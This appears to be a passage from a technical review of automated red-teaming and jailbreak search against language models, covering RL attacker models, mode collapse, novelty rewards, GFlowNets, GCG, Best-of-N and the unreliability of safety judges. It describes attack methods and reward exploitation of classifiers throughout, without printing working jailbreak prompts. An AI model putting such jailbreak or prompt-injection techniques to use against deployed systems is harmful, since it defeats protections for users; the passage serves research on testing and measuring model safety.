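Testers who want more plausible failures can add a likelihood term to the score, as adaptive stress testing does for aircraft. Xie and colleagues penalise suffixes that have low probability under their reference model. The penalty also helps when a developer blocks high-perplexity prompts, since such a filter would stop most GCG suffixes but let readable ones through. But a text's probability under a language model can differ from the probability that an attacker will send it. For example, a template that thousands of people copy from a website could score worse than a fluent sentence that nobody has ever typed.

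The worst-case argument also justifies a search only if it comes close to finding the worst case. On Llama-3, GCG with the usual opening failed on most of the requests for which the model could be made to give a harmful answer. Its failures therefore don't support the claim that the model never gives such answers, though any success disproves it.

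## Red-team models trained on a toxicity classifier's confidence

GCG's loss covers only the opening of an answer, and its suffixes rarely look like anything a person would type. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a slightly older paper from DeepMind, introduced a method that scores the whole answer and has a language model write readable prompts. In red teaming, testers act as attackers. The researchers wanted well-formed questions because these better represent the failures users may meet.

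A red-team model writes a question, the system under test replies, and a classifier estimates the probability r that the reply is offensive. The red-team model was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the system under test was a chatbot built on Gopher. The classifier was a smaller model that the team trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots.

The team first had the red-team model continue a list of questions to ask someone. Of 500,000 questions, 3.7 percent drew a reply that was classified as offensive. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the model to ask such questions more often. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's confidence that the reply is offensive. This reward is 2.3 when r is 0.9, 4.6 when it is 0.99 and 6.9 when it is 0.999. Raising r from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much reward as raising it from zero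 to 0.9, even though the reply already counted as offensive at 0.99.

Training penalized the red-team model in proportion to its KL divergence from its starting point, a measure of how much its word probabilities had changed. With the weakest penalty, over 40 percent of its questions drew an offensive reply, but 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by paid human testers.

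The chatbot's replies to the questions about invisibility may really have been offensive, but even if they were, these failures are unrepresentative. The 40 percent figure also does not estimate how often users would see an offensive reply. Even the 3.7 percent figure applies only to the questions Gopher tends to write, which may differ from those people ask.

### Why the attacker settles on a few prompts

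Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, Σ π(x)R(x), where π(x) is the probability that the red-team model writes prompt x and R(x) is the average reward for that prompt. This is a weighted average, so it is highest when all the weight is on the best prompt. If one prompt has an average reward of 0.95 and a thousand others have 0.94, the best strategy is to write the first prompt every time. If all the prompts had the same average reward, the model would still gain nothing by varying them. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model narrows its output to one or a few prompts in this way.

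The way the model learns makes collapse more likely. When a prompt does well early, the model writes it more often and writes other prompts less and less, so it has few chances to learn that they work too. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) add in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that a model whose choices are still partly random can keep repeating a few prompts it has already tried.

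In theory, the KL penalty should prevent a complete collapse. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the best strategy when the penalty has weight β. The model should write each prompt with a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(R(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the prompt's probability under the starting model. With β at 0.1, a prompt that earns 0.95 should be 2.7 times as common as an equally natural one that earns 0.85. With β at 0.01, it should be 22,000 times as common. A large β therefore preserves variety, but it also keeps the model close to a starting point that may be bad at finding failures. Hong and colleagues tried several weights, and none gave both varied and effective prompts.

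In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a red-team model against Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using plain reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The red-team model collapsed into writing almost identical prompts, 98 percent of which drew toxic replies from Gemma-2B. The team then tried the prompts on ten other models. The prompts worked 91 percent of the time on one model and never on the other nine.

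### Rewards for novelty

One remedy is to reward variety directly. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did this by including in the reward the average distance between the embeddings of prompts in the same batch. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers. With this term in the reward, 31 percent of the texts sampled from GPT-2-xl, an older OpenAI model, were toxic, compared with less than 1 percent without prompting.

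When the team removed the diversity term, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them led to toxic text. Collapse can therefore also leave a tester with no failures. In a second experiment, the team tried to make a version of GPT-3 write false statements. Without the diversity term, 61 of 100 prompts were identical.

Hong and colleagues reward each new prompt for differing from every earlier prompt in the training run, much as the driving tests reward dissimilar trajectories. One of their novelty rewards falls as the prompt shares more word sequences with earlier ones, and another falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. The team also added an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the model's choices. When they tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus had little effect on diversity, and the novelty rewards had more.

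In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out a flaw in judging a prompt's novelty by comparing its embedding with the whole history. Suppose the history contains 10,000 prompts and an unusual new prompt has an average similarity of 0.1 to them. If the model writes that prompt another 100 times, the average rises only to about 0.11, so the prompt still looks new. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours. After 16 repeats, the average similarity to those neighbours is 1, and the prompt no longer counts as novel.

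A novelty reward can also distract from the search for failures when the system under test rarely fails, because writing a new prompt is then easier than finding one that causes a failure. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Hong and colleagues' method found no prompts that drew toxic replies from Gemma-2B or Llama-2-7B-Chat. Hong and colleagues had reported 196 such prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they counted them with a different classifier.

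### Replies that only the classifier finds toxic

Hong and colleagues included four of their successful attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat in the main text. The prompts are harmless questions, such as a request to describe the best time the model ever had playing college football. The replies are polite but confused, and one says that college football is not a real or safe activity. The classifier gave the four replies toxicity probabilities of 94, 88, 85 and 51 percent, but few people would call any of them toxic. Four examples are too few to estimate how many of the 196 failures are spurious, though a team would normally choose examples that illustrate success.

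Classifier errors are a separate problem from collapse, since even a varied set of prompts can consist entirely of spurious failures. These errors matter most when the system under test rarely gives toxic replies. Suppose it gives a toxic reply to one prompt in 100,000, and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. About 99 percent of the flagged replies are then spurious, and the red-team model learns mainly from those.

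As a comparison for their main experiment, Casper and colleagues searched for false statements using a classifier trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims. The search raised the share of texts the classifier labeled false from 61 to 95 percent, but the texts showed no particular tendency to be false. Many described violent events without making a claim that could be true or false, and the classifier had no label other than "true" and "false" for them.

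For the main experiment, the team paid people to label 20,000 statements from GPT-3 as true, false or neither, and trained a classifier on those labels. When the team used that classifier, the prompts turned to US politics, and the share of texts classified as false rose from 30 to 74 percent. This is only weak evidence that the texts were actually false, because in validation the classifier correctly identified only 44 percent of false statements and 19 percent of "neither" statements. Some of the published examples are also too garbled to make a clear claim.

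Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the classifier by swapping it for another. They trained a red-team model against Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model, as the reward. They then scored the results with Llama Guard, a larger model built to judge whether a conversation is safe. The table shows the toxicity scores for four prompts, all of which Llama-2 refused.

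| What the prompt asked for | RoBERTa (used in training) | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies to exterminate an invented group | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Ways to poison an invented group | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Steps to torture a member of an invented group | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| A video with Nazis | 0.72 | 0.01 |

RoBERTa may have reacted to the violent or hateful words, which the refusals partly repeat. Lee and colleagues saw the same problem with the other reinforcement learning methods, so it isn't specific to one training method. They don't report how often the two classifiers disagreed overall, and they did not train a model on Llama Guard and rescore its prompts with RoBERTa. The four refusals show that RoBERTa was a poor reward for this system, but they don't show that Llama Guard is a good one. Lee and colleagues then used Llama Guard both to train and to evaluate attacks on the safety-trained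 models, so any response it wrongly flagged as harmful would count as a successful attack.

To check for misreading across whole runs, Zhao and colleagues rescored all the prompts from training with a second classifier that the red-team model had never encountered. Plain reinforcement learning had a much lower success rate on the second classifier. For methods that let the tester choose how hard to pursue toxicity, the gap between the two classifiers was largest at the highest success rates, as one would expect if the last gains in score came mostly from quirks of the first classifier.

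Zhao and colleagues argue that a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 is hardly more useful than one with 0.83, because the difference may reflect only the classifier's confidence. Instead of maximising the score, their method trains the red-team model to maximise novelty while keeping the average score at a level the tester sets, such as 0.7. The program gives toxicity more weight when the average is too low and less when it is high enough.

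At a success rate of about 87 percent, their method scored 0.75 on a measure of variety in wording, compared with 0.57 for Hong and colleagues' method and 0.04 for plain reinforcement learning. Its performance also dropped less when the second classifier did the scoring. But a non-toxic reply still counts as a success if the classifier mistakenly scores it above the threshold.

### Sampling in proportion to the reward

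Lee and colleagues changed the goal of training instead of adding a novelty reward. They used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. A prompt with twice the reward should appear twice as often, and prompts with equal rewards should appear equally often. Their reward is, in simplified notation,

R(x) = p(x)^(1/β) × q(x)^(1/γ).

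Here p(x) is the classifier's probability that the reply to x is toxic, averaged over several replies on a logarithmic scale, and q(x) is the probability of the prompt under an ordinary language model. Including q(x) favours natural text. The constants β and γ set the weight of each factor. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the classifier's score to the tenth power, and γ to 1.

The invented example below has four equally natural prompts. The system under test gives harmful replies to A, B and C but refuses D, and the classifier misclassifies the refusal as toxic. The last three columns show how often a fully trained red-team model would write each prompt, rounded to whole percentages.

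| Prompt | Classifier's score | Reply is harmful | Maximising the score | Proportional to the score | Proportional to its tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Yes | 0% | 26% | 28% |
| B | 0.85 | Yes | 0% | 24% | 16% |
| C | 0.80 | Yes | 0% | 23% | 9% |
| D | 0.95 | No | 100% | 27% | 48% |

A model that maximises the score writes only D, so the tester finds no real failures. Proportional sampling finds all three, but it writes D more often than any of them, and raising the scores to the tenth power increases D's share further. A perfect classifier would score D near zero, so the model would rarely write it. Similarly, in the real scores above, ignoring naturalness, the prompt that RoBERTa scored at 0.96 keeps two-thirds of the maximum reward after the tenth power, while Llama Guard's score of 0.02 would leave almost none.

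To reach these proportions, the training program minimises

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where Z stands for the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Suppose the model writes A half the time when its share should be 26 percent. The program then makes A less likely, although A has a high score. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty would keep making it more likely.

The GFlowNet's target has the same form as the best strategy under a KL penalty, so the difference from reinforcement learning is smaller than it first appears. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a kind of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness. GFlowNets do have a practical advantage, because they can keep learning from stored prompts, including ones the model no longer writes.

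The GFlowNet alone had a success rate of only 12 percent on Gemma-2B. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage, training a fresh copy of the red-team model to imitate all the stored prompts that scored above set levels of toxicity and naturalness. Each prompt counts equally, so the model no longer favours the highest-scoring prompts. The success rate rose to 85 percent, and the same prompts worked between 23 and 77 percent of the time on the ten other models.

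### Gibberish and Stable-GFlowNet

Unlike maximising, proportional sampling can fail when many small rewards add up to more than a few large ones. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stable-GFlowNet* that toxicity classifiers often give gibberish a score of 0.2 or 0.3. Suppose there are 1,000 real attacks that score 0.9 and a million gibberish prompts that score 0.25. Sampling in proportion to these scores would produce gibberish more than 99 percent of the time. When Kwon and colleagues trained GFlowNets on the raw classifier score, the models produced no successful attacks.

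A naturalness factor, like Lee and colleagues' q(x), suppresses gibberish but also keeps prompts close to what the starting model would write. Kwon and colleagues instead set the reward to zero if the average log-probability of a prompt's least likely tokens falls below a threshold. Otherwise, the reward depends only on toxicity, so unusual but readable prompts aren't penalized.

Their second change removes Z, which the training program can't calculate because there are far too many possible prompts. Standard GFlowNet training has to estimate it, and a bad estimate can itself cause collapse. Stable-GFlowNet compares two prompts at a time and minimises

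(log[π(x₁)/π(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])².

In the example above, the model should write A and C in the ratio 0.90 to 0.80 whatever the total is. The program also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise.

Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 prompts with each method against a small Qwen model and grouped similar successful prompts into clusters. The table shows averages over three trials. Rainbow Teaming fills a grid of styles and topics chosen in advance. Jailbreak-R1 is a larger attack model that the team used without retraining on this target.

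| Method | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet found about 45 times as many distinct attacks as plain reinforcement learning, although their success rates were almost the same. Much of its improvement over the standard GFlowNet came from the new test for gibberish. In a separate comparison, this test alone raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Comparing prompts in pairs raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121.

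This comparison used a newer version of Llama Guard for both the reward and the success rates. The clusters show that the prompts differ, but not that the replies are harmful, and a refusal misclassified as harmful can form its own cluster.

### A separate goal for each attack

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method in which a language model generates thousands of goals before the search begins, each with its own criterion for success. The red-team model then receives one goal at a time, and another language model estimates the probability that the target model's reply meets that goal's criterion. Because different replies earn rewards under different goals, no single prompt can earn the full reward for all of them.

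The attacks can still use similar tactics, for example if every prompt asks for a satirical article. The red-team model therefore makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward when an attempt differs from the earlier ones. To measure tactics separately from subject matter, the program removes the part of each prompt's embedding that the goals' embeddings account for, then compares what is left.

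The team tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo. For unsafe replies, half of the reward for success came from the goal's criterion and half from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The table shows success according to each, along with two measures of diversity (higher means more variety).

| Method | Overall diversity | Diversity of tactics | Success by moderation classifier | Success by goal's criterion |
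|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Novelty rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Separate goals, single attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| The same, with reward for new tactics | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The method increased diversity, but most of its successes did not match the specified goals. Beutel and colleagues explain that the red-team model often satisfied the moderation classifier and largely ignored the goal. This was possible because the reward averaged the two scores, so a reply that fully satisfied one and failed the other still received half the maximum reward. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplying the scores as an alternative, which would give such a reply a reward of zero.

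The goals worked better for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page. No general classifier can detect success here, because the same reply may be right for one request and wrong for another, so the goal's criterion was the only measure of success in the reward. The trained models succeeded in 32 to 42 percent of attempts, compared with 2 percent for an untrained model.

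### Retraining the system under test

Yun and colleagues change the system under test during the search. After each round, they train it to refuse the prompts that have worked so far, so those prompts stop earning a reward. They also reset the red-team model, which then has to search for other weaknesses. They use five rounds by default, which takes about 6 percent more training time than a GFlowNet alone.

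Researchers compared Active Attacks with an ordinary GFlowNet by training a system on the prompts from one method and attacking it with the prompts from the other. The system trained on the GFlowNet's prompts still gave harmful replies to 31 percent of the prompts from Active Attacks. The system trained on prompts from Active Attacks gave harmful replies to only 0.07 percent of the GFlowNet's prompts. Active Attacks therefore seems to cover nearly all the failures the GFlowNet found, as well as some the GFlowNet missed. Kwon and colleagues report a similar imbalance in favour of Stable-GFlowNet, 22.5 percent against 0.03 percent.

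Retraining the system removes the reward for a prompt only if the failure is real. If the classifier scores a refusal as toxic, as RoBERTa did, teaching the system to refuse may leave the score just as high. Prompts that draw such refusals could then make up a growing share of what the search finds in later rounds. Yun and colleagues also obtained good results with a second classifier as the reward, but this doesn't rule out errors in either classifier.

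### What a diversity figure measures

Yun and colleagues found that prompts can be far apart by the usual measure, embedding distance, and still concentrate on a few kinds of harm. For example, one GFlowNet generated many variations on finding someone's home address. The team therefore proposed a second measure, categorical distance, the share of prompt pairs in which Llama Guard assigns the two prompts to different harm categories. If 90 percent of prompts concern privacy and 10 percent concern hate, the categorical distance is only 0.18, however much the wording varies.

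Counting harm categories also has limits. The published examples from Active Attacks include a yes-or-no question about whether it is wrong to want to hurt people, which Llama Guard classifies as violent crime. That is a different category from privacy, but an answer to the question is little evidence of whether the system would help someone commit a violent crime. The count also misses any category the classifier lacks. When Zhao and colleagues switched to Llama Guard as the reward, their method found cybersecurity attacks that it had missed with the earlier classifier.

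A search can also earn a reward for diversity without finding different failures. Beutel and colleagues had to penalise long prompts because the red-team model could raise its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text. They also report that the novelty method's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite a seemingly high diversity score.

All these measures compare the prompts with one another, but coverage depends on which failures users would meet. A search could find 134 distinct attacks and miss the one that causes most harmful replies in actual use. Perez and colleagues warn that a failure with only a few generated examples may be more common after release, so they recommend examining small groups of failures as well as large ones. They also found that 36 percent of human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of the red-team models'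 questions, so people and models were probably finding partly different failures.

Testing one method's prompts on a system trained to resist another method's prompts is a better guide, because it can reveal failures that the other method missed, though both methods may miss the same ones. A tester could instead collect failures from real conversations, have people confirm them, and count how many resemble something the search found. Delecki and colleagues' coverage measure for adaptive stress testing is much the same, but it uses failures from random sampling instead of real conversations.

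## Jailbreak search with a language-model judge in the loop

A judge can also guide the search for a single jailbreak prompt, without training a red-team model. A program can change the prompt step by step to raise the judge's score, or it can sample many answers and count the request as a success if the judge flags any of them. Changing the prompt to raise the score may steer the search towards harmless answers that the judge misclassifies. Sampling many answers can also produce a false success, because each extra answer gives the judge another chance to misclassify a harmless one.

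### Raising the judge's score directly

Geisler and colleagues kept GCG's way of changing a suffix token by token but replaced its target, the probability of a fixed compliant opening. Their objective is the average reward over the model's own answers,

Σ p(y | x) × R(y), summed over every answer y,

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and R(y) is the judge's score from 0 to 1. If R(y) equals the true probability that y is harmful, this sum is the total probability of a harmful answer. But if the judge gives a harmless answer a score of 0.9, the search gains as much from it as from a harmful answer with the same score.

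The program uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, and estimates the average reward from up to four answers at each step. Each answer gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the others. The program then looks for token changes that make answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If the rewards are 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the first answer gets a weight of 0.9 and the others get −0.3 each. A small constant gives the search a direction even when all the rewards are equal.

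One of the four answers starts with the usual compliant opening, one is the model's most likely answer, and one is random. The fourth is a harmful answer from earlier in the search, which the program stored because the judge gave it a reward above 0.2. On Llama-3-8B, adding this stored answer raised the success rate from 34 to 56 percent, and adding the model's most likely answer raised it to 73 percent. But if the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one, the program could store that answer and keep making it more likely.

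The judge is a classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests. It outputs "yes" if an answer shows the harmful behaviour, and the reward depends on how much more likely "yes" is than any other output. The reward is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the search hits plateaus like those in the car's gear requirements. To get more guidance, the team also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each answer.

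The table shows percentage success rates on 200 HarmBench requests. PGD (projected gradient descent), a second search method, adjusts all the tokens of the suffix at once.

| Model | GCG, compliant opening | GCG, judge's score | PGD, compliant opening | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
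| Llama-3-8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

In the GCG searches, the same classifier supplied the rewards and counted the successes, so any classifier error that the search exploited would also raise the reported success rate. The PGD searches used a different HarmBench judge for rewards, and their success rates still rose on all five models, though by only five points on Llama-2. The gains are therefore unlikely to come entirely from one classifier's errors, but both judges come from the same benchmark and may share errors.

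The abstract also reports an increase from 2 to 50 percent against circuit breakers, a defence that makes a model produce incoherent text instead of harmful answers. The 50 percent covers only requests where an earlier attack on the undefended model had worked, and these searches started from the harmful answers that attack produced. Without this help, the rate was 23 percent.

Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's shortcomings affect their objective. They saw no systematic problems in the randomly chosen examples they publish, and they expect the attack to get stronger as judges improve. Reading examples can reveal gross errors but doesn't measure how many successes are spurious.

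Optimisation can raise a judge's score without improving the answer. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered deliberately poor translations, summaries, code and maths solutions until language-model judges rated them more highly. Their attacker writes the text that the judge reads, but a jailbreak search controls only the prompt and has to get the target model to produce the misleading text, which is probably harder.

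The HarmBench classifier can also miss harmful answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used GCG on text shown to the classifier and reversed 21 of 30 confident, correct verdicts of "harmful". Two people checked 80 of the answers that escaped detection in Gao's tests and found that all 80 were still harmful.

### Sampling until the judge flags an answer

Best-of-N uses no gradient and instead makes small random changes to the characters of a request. It collects an answer to each version and counts the request as a success if the judge flags any of the answers. The judge's verdicts don't influence the prompts, but a large number of attempts gives the judge many chances to be wrong.

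Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers. Across 100 harmless answers to one request, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Across 1,000 answers, it is over 99.99 percent. Keeping this chance below 5 percent across 10,000 answers would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless answer in 200,000.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all the errors fall on answers to 1 percent of requests, only those requests are affected, however many answers the program samples. Real judges' errors probably fall between these two cases, because judges tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of answer.

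Precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, depends on how often the search produces harmful answers as well as on the judge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers but also flags 30 percent of harmless ones. It flags 45 harmful answers and 285 harmless ones, for a precision of about 14 percent. If half of the answers were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 75 percent. A judge's precision on one collection of answers therefore may not hold for a search that rarely succeeds.

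In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate the judge's verdict from the success criterion it stands in for, and argue that conclusions about safety concern the criterion. They also warn against comparing a success rate for single answers with one for the best of many answers, which they liken to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. In an experiment with 100 requests, they picked the best answer to each request using either a separate scorer or the judge itself, and the judge then decided whether that answer was a success. For the same set of answers, picking with the judge can never give a lower success rate, because it counts every request for which the judge would flag any answer as a success, rightly or wrongly.

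### The Coin Flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a preprint from March 2026, uses human labels to measure how such errors affect jailbreak results. The team took 100 requests from HarmBench and used them on four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They tried five attacks:

- Direct prompting sends the plain request and samples several answers.
- GCG optimises a suffix for the compliant opening.
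- GCG-REINFORCE is the method of Geisler and colleagues.
- Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, using the target's answers and a judge's feedback.

A version of the StrongReject judge first scored every answer from 0 to 1. People then labelled only answers scoring above 0.5, because almost all the others were refusals or irrelevant text. The team labelled 2,370 answers and workers hired through Labelbox labelled 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The workers first had to pass a ten-question quiz. The team reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts.

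The labels run from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Answers labeled 3 or above counted as harmful, including partial compliance with significant caveats.

The preprint reports 1,437 harmful answers (78 percent) and 5,205 harmless ones (22 percent). The percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22 percent of the 6,642 total. The preprint also states that each level has fewer answers than the one before, so the two harmless levels must contain at least 40 percent of the answers, not 22 percent. By these counts, people confirmed only about one in five of the answers that StrongReject had flagged, although this share depends on the mix of attacks and models in the sample.

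The team then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. Half of the 2,746 labelled answers in the test set were harmful, so random guessing would be right half the time, and many results were close to that. For direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45 percent of the time on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent on answers from Gemma-27B.

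A different threshold would not have solved the problem. The team used AUROC to measure how well JailJudge ranked the answers from Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scores would give 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. Once a search has reached answers like these, JailJudge's scores give it almost no direction.

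Direct prompting, which optimises nothing, was among the hardest attacks to judge on Llama-3.1-8B. Judges can therefore do as badly without optimisation as they did on GCG-REINFORCE, so that result alone is not enough to conclude that optimisation exploited the judge.

The team also compared answers from early and late in the attacks. Human ratings of harm did not clearly rise as optimisation continued, and the judges' scores did not rise consistently either.

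The team corrected the success rates by multiplying each attack's reported rate by the judge's precision on that attack. In the preprint's opening example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Two invented attacks show how this can happen. If the first has a reported rate of 95 percent and the judge's precision on it is 20 percent, its corrected rate is 19 percent. If the second has a reported rate of 60 percent and a precision of 50 percent, its corrected rate is 30 percent, which puts it ahead of the first.

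### Labels only for flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that judges perform on average only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations. This conclusion is too broad because every labelled answer had already passed StrongReject's threshold, which removed most refusals and many other harmless answers that judges recognise easily.

Suppose an attack produces 900 plain refusals, 100 harmless answers that look compliant and 100 harmful answers. Every judge labels the refusals harmless and everything else harmful, so each is right on 1,000 of the 1,100 answers, or about 91 percent. If one judge filters out the answers it labels harmless, 200 remain, and every other judge is right on half of them. Their accuracy falls only because the filter removed the refusals, which they all labelled correctly.

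The low accuracy still matters because flagged answers make up the reported success rate. It also suggests that judges share errors, since a judge whose errors were unrelated to StrongReject's should recognise many of the harmless answers that StrongReject flagged.

The filter makes the flat human ratings harder to interpret. An attack may improve by turning refusals into compliant answers, but nobody rated the refusals. The team acknowledges that the filter is probably why ratings started fairly high. They take the flat ratings as support for the idea that attacks overcome a model's refusals without making the content that follows more harmful. If so, optimisation could still produce many more jailbreaks.

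The human labels also measure whether the model tried to comply, so raters could mark an answer as harmful even if its instructions would not work. Zhu and colleagues' hand labels required a complete and realistic answer. By that stricter standard, even fewer of the flagged answers would probably have counted as harmful.

### Why other studies find high agreement

Most other studies report much better results for judges. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of three experts on 92 of 100 answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on a set of 400 answers that included refusals and a set of 330 that did not. The best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was right on 92 percent of the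 first set and 95 percent of the second. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a check of an automated judge on 600 jailbreak attempts, most of them against Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The table shows the error rates from these studies. The shares that JADES missed are calculated from Mu's other figures. The last two columns show what each judge's precision would be, at the same error rates, if 5 percent or 1 percent of the answers a search produced were harmful.

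| Judge and study | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Precision at 5% harmful | Precision at 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Park and colleagues | 4.8% | 13.2% | 49% | 15% |
| JADES with refusals, Mu | 5.8% | 9.5% | 45% | 14% |
| JADES without refusals, Mu | 3.9% | 8.2% | 55% | 19% |
| Automated judge, *AI Security Leaderboard* | 2.3% | 23.6% | 64% | 25% |

All of these judges look reliable on a test set with many harmful answers, but if only 1 percent of answers were harmful, at least three-quarters of their flags would be wrong. StrongReject's precision of about 22 percent in the audit is in the same range, so a judge doesn't have to be unusually bad to have precision that low. Harmful answers can easily be this rare in a Best-of-N search, which may need thousands of attempts to get one.

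The near-chance accuracy is more likely to come from the filter combined with shared errors than from the rarity of harmful answers or the absence of refusals. The only harmless answers the filter kept were ones that had already misled one judge. Rarity can't explain the result, because the team tested the other judges on a balanced set. Leaving out refusals doesn't fully explain it, since JADES did well on Mu's set without them. By contrast, Gao measured a precision of 83.5 percent for the HarmBench classifier on 596 labelled answers from the classifier's own validation set, and it caught 97.4 percent of the harmful answers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an accuracy of 82 percent for the same classifier in a small comparison with human labels.

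The studies also used different judges and target models. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same Qwen model, while the HarmBench classifier in the audit was a fine-tuned version of the older Llama 2. GPT-4's low error rate is also uncertain, because it corresponds to three false positives among only 62 harmless answers. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent.

Some disagreement comes from what each judge counts as a success. *JailMeter* (2026) examined the JailbreakRadar judge on the set of 330 answers without refusals. The judge caught 98.6 percent of the harmful answers, but its precision was only 29 percent, compared with 22 percent for flagging every answer, because it tended to count any answer that complied with the request as a jailbreak. Gao found that three general chat models used as judges had the opposite problem of missing harmful answers. On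 the 596 answers from the HarmBench classifier's validation set, they caught between 6 and 65 percent of the harmful ones. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

### More flags, corrected rates and panels

The audit team recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 20 percent of flagged answers are real jailbreaks and the answers are independent, collecting ten raises the chance of finding at least one real jailbreak from 20 to 89 percent. Collecting more helps little if the model keeps giving the same misleading answer.

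The number of flags also means little without the number of attempts. In the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, requiring five flags would reduce the chance of a false success in 100 attempts from 63 percent to 0.3 percent. In 10,000 attempts, the judge would wrongly flag about 100 answers, so the requirement would not prevent a false success. Requiring five flags could also hide a real failure that occurs only once or twice.

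Correcting for precision is more direct, but it needs human labels for each combination of attack and model. The audit's correction also assumes that each successful request has only one flagged answer. Best-of-N may produce many flagged answers for the same request, which raises the chance that at least one is real, so the correction can understate how many requests the attack broke.

The correction doesn't add back harmful answers that the judge missed, either. For single answers, a tester can account for both kinds of error with the formula

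true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f),

where s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless answers that it flags. In the earlier example, the judge flags 33 percent of answers, s is 90 percent and f is 30 percent, so the true share is 5 percent. But if f is really 28 percent, the result is 8 percent, so small errors in measuring the judge matter a great deal when jailbreaks are rare. To estimate s, people also have to label answers that the judge did not flag. *AI Security Leaderboard* did this for Grok and Gemini with a sample balanced between the two verdicts.

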